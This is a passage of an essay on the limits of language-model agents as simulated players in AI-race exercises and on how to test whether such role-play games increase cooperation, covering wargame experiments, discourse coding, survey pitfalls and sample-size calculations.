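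Models can be too selfish as well as too agreeable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave less weight to their partner's preferences than human pairs did, and were more likely to compromise when it raised their own rewards. Unlike people, they did not adjust to each other. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that models often match people on average, but that some studies find them more cooperative and altruistic than people. Designers therefore have no standard correction that would make a simulation's results match human behaviour.

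### Wording, memory and model versions

Part of the trouble is that a model can produce a sensible-looking move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race in only 22 per cent of cases and calculated an expected payoff correctly in only 17 per cent. They did not run this test on the larger models in the table, which may well understand the game better. Anyone who builds a simulation should first check that the model understands the game, since an error in one round carries over into the next.

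The researchers also presented the same game to Qwen through eight different stories, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The choice of story changed the share of unsafe moves by as much as 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but had no effect when Q meant safe. Strategy cannot explain these differences, because the letters don't affect the incentives and the model failed a comprehension test on this version of the game.

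Instructions about character have an even larger effect. Telling a model that its executive loves risk rather than avoids it raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas taste for risk had hardly mattered among the human players. Lamparth's models had ignored extreme personalities, but these newer models, in a different game, follow the role description so closely that the person who writes it largely decides the outcome.

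Another difficulty is that a model may recite the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma instead of responding to the other player, because textbooks and websites in its training data describe the game thousands of times. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues renamed the two choices "green" and "brown" to make recognition less likely. A simulation of an AI race can't disguise its subject this way, because the players have to know that they are running AI companies. Their training data probably include forecasts such as *AI 2027*, along with years of commentary on the companies they play. When Claude plays Anthropic cautiously, it may be repeating Anthropic's public reputation, so its caution is poor evidence of what the company's board would do with a rival a month behind.

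Results also go out of date as models change. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The partners had a good, bad or unknown reputation, played generously or exploitatively, and showed matching or misleading facial expressions. The older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) completed 702 runs each, and the newer ones (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2), which reason at length before answering, completed 180 each.

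The older models cooperated more with partners who showed friendly expressions. Among the newer models, this effect disappeared overall, and the partner's actions mattered far more. They cooperated with generous partners 91 per cent of the time and with exploitative ones 18 per cent. De Melo and colleagues also tried a harmony game, in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some of the distrust that researchers saw in earlier models may therefore have been misunderstanding of the game.

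The newer models differed in how they played the last round. Against a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3's choice depended on reputation and expression. Many races in Intelligence Rising also broke down in the final minutes. A designer testing whether an agreement can survive a known ending would reach opposite conclusions with Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and neither result would be much evidence of how a government or a company would behave. Unlike real rivals, the scripted partners also never adapted to the models.

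Running more games does not fix any of these problems, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how one model plays. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated one analysis 20 times and got almost the same curves each time, but the curves still differed from the human ones.

### A machine in the rival's seat

A simulated player might be more useful if it plays against people. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries responded to a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how the organisers gave the model a list of Russian priorities and institutions to weigh, then asked the players and four outside experts on Russia how realistic it had been.

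They found ChatGPT's behaviour coherent. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned some oil exports and released staged film of the inspection, which split the allies over whether to press on. But the experts thought it far too calm. It never made a nuclear threat or a wild gesture, although they expect both from Moscow. Some of that restraint came from the organisers, whose instructions penalised escalation. ChatGPT also got facts wrong. It offered Poland favourable terms for liquefied gas that Russia does not sell it, and cited a maritime convention for a safety zone that the convention does not provide for, a mistake the Latvian representative noticed.

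No human team played Russia for comparison, and Wolfe concedes that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently hard to validate. A model could still play a developer that refuses to attend an exercise, which would at least make the other players plan for that developer. The real company will probably be less orderly than the model, and a deal that worked in the exercise may fail if the actual chief executive is proud or bitter about a former colleague.

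People may also play differently because their opponent is a machine. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) includes an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes on a guessing game in which players who expect very logical opponents choose low numbers. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. Players who treat a simulated rival as a calculating machine would get little practice at judging whether a human rival can be trusted.

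### Models as mediators

A language model can also mediate between people to help them agree. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a divisive political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. It then revised the statement after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

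These participants were citizens expressing their views, and they had no money at stake and no reason to mislead the mediator. A developer negotiating a slowdown does have money at stake, and it has a reason to mislead, because it would have to reveal how far ahead it is, or how long a delay it could bear, before a mediator could find terms that suit everyone. In principle, a machine could receive each side's limit in private and announce only whether the limits overlap. But the companies that build the most capable models are the ones that would be negotiating, and OpenAI is unlikely to give this information to a mediator made by Google.

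Bargaining experiments come somewhat closer to this situation. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games with help from a language model, which could give unprompted advice, comment on a player's own ideas or bargain on the player's behalf. The players had separate interests, and a deal between two of them changed what the third could get.

*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents a free platform, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, on which people and language models can talk, vote and negotiate in real time. Researchers can assemble such experiments from ready-made stages, such as surveys, group chats, elections and payments, instead of building them from scratch, and can add a model as a participant or mediator. One psychology team used the platform to put 1,000 people into groups of four, which chatted and then elected a leader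 whose performance determined everyone's pay. A member of the team said that programming the task elsewhere would have taken at least two or three months.

In the platform's first year of public use, 88 account holders created 597 experiments, and it recorded 9,195 entries by participants. Many of the experiments were only trials. Of the 222 created in the last six months, 74 per cent had no participants, and 39 per cent used models as participants or mediators.

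When people and models talked together, the models at first answered nearly every message, and faster versions dominated the conversation. The developers added a typing delay and made each model decide whether to reply. Some models made puns on the animal names that hid people's identities.

Deliberate Lab could host an AI race in which players chat, make pledges and then choose in secret, with a mediator that sees their private survey answers. This would suit invented companies, but real developers could not bring real secrets to it, because the experimenter can watch every participant's screen. Qian and colleagues also suggest using simulated participants to test a design before recruiting people, which may be their best use in AI exercises. If a simulated team finds a loophole in a treaty, or a way to win that the designer overlooked, the flaw is real whether or not people would have played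 the same way.

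## How to test whether an exercise increases cooperation

After removing a game's loopholes, researchers still have to test whether playing it makes people more cooperative. They need to define cooperation, compare players with similar people who spent the same afternoon on something else, and run enough sessions to tell an effect from chance. Nobody appears to have done all of this for an AI exercise.

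### What to measure

The measures below run roughly from the weakest evidence of cooperation to the strongest.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask players whether the session was worthwhile | People can enjoy a game in which everyone cheats |
| Knowledge | Test players on the risks and on rivals' incentives | Players may learn why cheating pays |
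| Stated willingness | Ask whether they would support a joint slowdown | Saying yes costs nothing |
| Choices in a separate paid game | Let players gain or lose real money by trusting each other | The stakes are tiny compared with a company's |
| Agreements reached in play | Count the sessions in which rival teams sign one | The rules or the facilitator can make signing easy |
| Commitments adopted outside | Record what the players' organisations later promise | They might have promised it anyway |
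| Commitments kept | Check what they do when breaking the promise would pay | Breaches can stay hidden for years |

The order of the middle items is debatable. A choice in a paid game costs the player money, while an agreement made during play costs nothing but more closely resembles a real agreement between developers. A good study would collect both.

Malhotra and Liyanage's study in Sri Lanka is one of the few that measured more than stated willingness. It compared participants' donations with those of control groups.

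Kept commitments are hard to count because a promise is tested only when there is a reason to break it. A developer that has promised to pause at a certain level of capability has not yet had to keep that promise if it has not reached that level. Researchers should therefore list likely temptations in advance, such as a rival's surprise release, and count only the occasions when one arises.

### Scoring a negotiation

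A count of signed agreements leaves out how the parties negotiated. Two groups may both fail to agree, one after trading insults and the other after coming close. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, which researchers who study parliaments use to score such differences. The index draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people should settle on rules by giving and criticising reasons.

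Coders read a transcript and score every speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. They use seven scores:

- **Participation:** whether the speaker could talk without disruptive interruptions.
- **Level of justification:** how complete the speaker's reasons are, from 0 to 3.
- **Content of justification:** whether the speaker appeals to the interests of particular groups, to the common good or to both.
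- **Respect:** three separate scores, for the groups a policy would help, for other people's demands and for counterarguments.
- **Constructive politics:** 0 for holding to a position, 1 for a compromise that belongs to some other debate, and 2 for a compromise on the matter at hand.

In an AI game, a player who says only "we should all delay by six months" would score 0 for justification. The player would score 1 for adding "because of cyberattacks" without explaining how a delay would help, and 2 for explaining that outside testers need six months to find out whether the model can break into a power grid. A second complete reason would raise the score to 3.

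Two of the index's authors tried it on a five-hour debate in the House of Commons in 1998. They coded 56 speeches separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5 per cent. Raw agreement can be flattering, though, because two coders who give nearly every speech the same score will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

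The coders agreed on 89.3 per cent of speeches both for respect towards demands and for respect towards counterarguments. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84 for demands and 0.56 for counterarguments. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 31 per cent agreement on demands and 76 per cent on counterarguments, because counterarguments were so rare that both coders would usually choose "not applicable".

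In a trial, the coders should also be blind to which transcripts come from people who played the game. A coder who knows this and hopes the game works may read goodwill into an ambiguous remark. The two authors did not have this problem because they coded a single debate, with no groups to compare.

Coders can agree with each other and still be measuring the wrong thing. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues acknowledge this about their own index in *Conclusion and research outlook* (2009). Bächtiger and Lindell add that researchers have no threshold for high or low quality. The index can therefore show that one group argued better than another, but not that either argued well enough to reach a deal. In the Commons debate, all 56 speeches scored 0 for constructive politics. For competing developers, constructive politics is probably the most important of the seven scores, so I would report it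 separately from the total.

Steenbergen and colleagues left out sincerity because nobody can observe what a speaker really wants. A game with secret moves partly avoids this problem, because researchers can compare what a team promised aloud with the order it gave the facilitator a few minutes later.

### What a before-and-after survey misses

The easiest way to evaluate an exercise is to ask participants the same questions before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, shows how much this method leaves unanswered. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why he thinks superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience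 asked questions for another 13.

About 180 people attended. The survey was answered by 129 people before the event and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Their average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

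A split of 29 to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what caused the change. The arguments may have persuaded people, but people may also have sensed which answer the speaker wanted, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, or thought harder when they saw the question again. Comparing this audience with a similar one that took the same surveys before and after an hour on another subject would have been much more informative.

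Missing responses could also affect the result. The 40 people who answered only the first survey would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel out the rise among the 89, which seems unlikely. But about 50 members of the audience never took the first survey, and everyone there had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. However, the survey asked about previous knowledge only after the event, when people who had just been shaken might feel that they had known very little. If the pattern is real, it suggests that developers' staff would be hard to persuade, because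 they resemble the experts.

The study also provides a baseline for judging games. If an hour of talk can raise estimates of the risk by six points, a four-hour role-play that raises them by the same amount has shown no advantage over a lecture.

Intelligence Rising relies partly on the same kind of survey. According to CSER, its evaluation combines questionnaires before and after play, observation during the game and assessments by the facilitators. On an undated page, CSER promises publications "shortly", and Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited an evaluation of participants by Mani and colleagues as forthcoming in 2024. As of October 2026 the evaluation does not seem to have been published, though it may have come out under another title. It could show whether players' views of their rivals changed, which the facilitators can only guess at. But CSER does not mention a comparison group, and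 without one the results would be open to the same doubts as the Harvard study.

### Randomised wargames

Researchers who study nuclear war run the same wargame many times, randomly assign players to different versions of it, and compare the results. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues helped launch this approach in 2018 with *Next-generation wargames*, and some of them then built a game for it called SIGNAL.

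According to *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022), researchers running such a game must assign players at random, repeat the game under identical conditions, change one thing at a time, record what players do, and avoid nudging them towards the expected result. Most AI role-plays fall short on several of these requirements because facilitators improvise, nobody records side conversations, and questions such as "will you comply or defect?" nudge players towards the expected result.

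In the game SIGNAL, three players run the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds. Fixed rules replace the facilitator, and the online version records every move and message. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used 425 games to study whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only large nuclear weapons. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable electronics.

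The researchers gave people similar choices in a survey, where the extra weapons made escalation significantly more likely. The effect was weaker in the game. This does not prove that the two settings differ, but it is a reason to be wary of asking people in a questionnaire how they would treat a rival, since no rival responds to their choices.

A larger team game is more like the AI exercises. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of an invented state in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four versions: the team could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, had a weakness in its own, had both, or had neither. Overconfidence in the ability to hack led to the most dangerous behaviour.

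Organisers of an AI game could copy this design by giving half of their groups a treaty with inspections and the other half the same treaty without them, then counting how many treaties last in each half. That would show far more clearly than the facilitators' memories whether inspections help. But these experiments show only how a rule affects moves inside the game, because everyone in them plays. Measuring how playing affects people's later behaviour requires a comparison with people who did not play.

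Wargamers disagree about how far to take experimental control. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2021) recommend wargames to political scientists for their "ecological validity", meaning that people in a game behave somewhat as they would in life. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, summarises their reasons: players are immersed in the situation, may be real experts, deal with other people and live with the results of their decisions. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider accept that making a game more absorbing can make it harder to tell what caused a result.

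SIGNAL's designers chose experimental control, and they admit that their game lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that other games provide. The game designer ED McGrady takes the opposite side in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming*, calling wargames "unrepeatable, chaotic, vague, and messy events" that are not experiments unless somebody has painstakingly designed them as such. He values them for the ambition, greed and misunderstanding that people bring to them, which a tidier game might lose.

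Tecott questions whether even an absorbing game can reproduce the stress of a decision that may kill millions, and she warns that adjudicators sometimes push play in the direction they want. It is also unclear how much the choice of players matters. Reddie (2024) still lists the comparison between elite and non-elite players as an open question.

This dispute is less of an obstacle to testing an AI exercise than it may seem. If the question is whether a whole afternoon of role-play makes people more cooperative, the afternoon can be as chaotic as McGrady wants, but researchers must control who plays and what everyone does afterwards.

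### A trial of the game against a briefing

A trial could work as follows:

1. Organisers invite people to a half-day session on competition between AI developers and explain that it will take one of two formats. Everyone answers a survey before learning which.
2. The researchers pair similar sessions, such as two groups of officials or two university classes, and toss a coin to decide which of the pair will play the game.
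3. One group plays for four hours, including the debrief. The other has a four-hour briefing on the same scenario, with plenty of time for discussion, in which participants speak as themselves.
4. Everyone then takes part in a short paid race, run by staff who do not know which format the group had.
5. Each group negotiates a joint commitment before a final race for more money, in which members can secretly break it.
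6. Six months later, the researchers contact everyone again.

The coin flip assigns whole sessions rather than individual players, because players in a session influence each other and the facilitator influences all of them. The briefing needs to include discussion. Balliet found that conversation alone has a large effect on cooperation, and researchers might otherwise attribute that effect to the role-play.

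The paid race can use the assurance game from the theory section (version two of the table), with payoffs in pounds. In a session of ten, each person chooses between careful and fast nine times, once for each of the others, and learns no results until the end. Each player's score is the number of times they chose careful, from 0 to 9. The researchers pay out on one choice drawn at random. The players also estimate how likely each of the others is to be careful, and earn a little more if they are right. In this game, careful is the better choice once that likelihood passes two-thirds, so researchers could use the estimates to tell whether the exercise moved people past that threshold or only closer to it.

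Researchers can also record whether the group reached an agreement in the final negotiation and whether its members kept it. Blind coders can score the transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index. Researchers should use this negotiation rather than the one inside the role-play because a group that only had a briefing has no in-game agreements to count.

The researchers should preregister the trial by publishing their main measure, the number of sessions and the method of analysis before the first session. Otherwise, they can too easily find a success by chance. If an exercise has no effect and they test seven independent measures at the 5 per cent level, they have a 30 per cent chance of at least one false success. The plan should also account for possible harm, because players who have just seen a partner cheat may trust people less than those who attended a briefing instead.

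At the six-month follow-up, participants could repeat the paid race online and report what they had done at work, with documents where possible. A dated proposal to share test results with a competitor is better evidence than a participant's recollection of becoming more open. People who had hoped to play but were given a briefing instead may be less willing to reply, so the researchers should pay both groups equally and report how many people in each group responded.

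### How many sessions it would take

Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance. The trial then has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. On a bell curve these two requirements correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96. For a score such as the number of careful choices, the formula is:

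players per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

An arm is one of the two groups being compared, and d is the effect in standard deviations. If d is 0.3, the average player would be more cooperative than about 62 per cent of the people who had the briefing, and the formula gives about 174 people per arm.

That would be enough only if the participants were independent of each other. Ten people in one session share a facilitator, a story and a mood, so the tenth adds less information than the first. The correction is:

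design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of players in a session and r is the within-session correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions. With ten players and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Each arm then needs about 488 people, which rounds up to 49 full sessions, so the whole trial needs 98 sessions and 980 people.

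These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and the correlation of 0.2 is a guess until somebody measures it.

| Assumptions | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|
| Effect 0.3, ten players, correlation 0.2 | 49 |
| Effect 0.5 instead | 18 |
| Effect 0.2 instead | 110 |
| Correlation 0.05 instead | 26 |
| Twenty players per session instead | 42 |

Adding participants to each session helps little. If outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.2, each arm needs at least 35 sessions, however many people attend each one.

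An effect of 0.3 may be optimistic. World Climate's before-and-after changes ranged from 0.20 to 0.38, and a game's advantage over a good briefing is probably smaller. Someone planning a funded trial might prefer to budget for 110 sessions per arm.

Agreements need a different formula, because each session either produces one or does not:

sessions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

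The two values of p are the shares of sessions that reach agreement in each arm. Detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent takes about 91 sessions per arm (7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04). Adding players to each session does not reduce this number unless it changes how often groups agree. If the test instead counts sessions whose agreements are kept, and half of all agreements are kept in both arms, the rise is from 15 to 25 per cent and each arm needs almost 250 sessions.

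At the pace of Intelligence Rising's 43 games, 49 game sessions would take more than four years and 91 would take about eight, not counting the briefings. Several organisers would have to share the work, or the test would have to use a shorter online game.

A pilot with ten sessions per arm would help find practical problems and estimate the correlation. But it would miss a real effect of 0.3 about three times in four, so it would be nearly useless for deciding whether the game works.

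### When there are only a handful of developers

No trial of this kind is possible with the frontier developers. Suppose three out of six, chosen at random, play the game. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if exactly those three became more cooperative, luck would produce the same result 1 time in 20. The companies also react to each other, as OpenAI did in September when it promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. And a pact between all six would be a single event, with nothing to compare it to. The large trial would have to use students, officials and ordinary company staff, and other methods would have to test whether its results apply to chief executives.

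One method is process tracing, in which investigators reconstruct a decision step by step and ask what they would expect to find at each step if the exercise had influenced it, and what they would expect if it had not. Before the session, they need to have each company deposit its current position with a neutral party. Afterwards they can compare dated drafts and interview participants separately. Some findings would rule out an influence, for example if the person who wrote a clause had neither attended the session nor spoken to anyone who had.

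Investigators can estimate how much other findings raise the probability that a clause came from the exercise. Suppose they start at 10 per cent, then find a memo that is eight times as likely to exist if the clause came from the exercise as if it did not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, or about 47 per cent. A second, independent find of the same strength would raise the probability to 88 per cent.

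Organisers could also have each company run the exercise with its own staff, in a different month chosen by lot. A new law or a serious cyberattack would tend to affect all the companies at about the same time. If they instead change in the order of the draw, each soon after its own session, the exercise is a more plausible explanation. Six companies can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match would be very unlikely to happen by chance. In practice the companies would copy one another and argue about dates, and the method only suits steps that a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators. For a joint exercise, organisers could have the companies rehearse incident reports, shared tests, inspections and release delays in a random order over a year, and watch whether real talks advance in the same order.

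Forecasts recorded before a joint session can stand in for the missing comparison group. Independent forecasters would estimate how likely certain commitments are within a year if no session takes place. If they give each of five commitments a 20 per cent chance, about one should happen. Four or more would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the commitments were independent. But they are not independent, since one frightening incident could bring about all five, so the forecasters should also cover commitments that the session will not discuss. If more of those happen than forecast as well, the cause is probably something that affected the whole industry, like the incidents of summer 2026.

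The delegates could also make forecasts. Before and after the session, each would privately estimate the probability that each rival will take a given step, and the organisers would later compare the estimates with what happened. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the step happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a delegate raises their estimate that a rival will delay its next model from 40 to 80 per cent, and the rival releases it on schedule. A survey at the end of the day would have recorded that change as a gain in trust, although it increased the delegate's error from 0.16 to 0.64.
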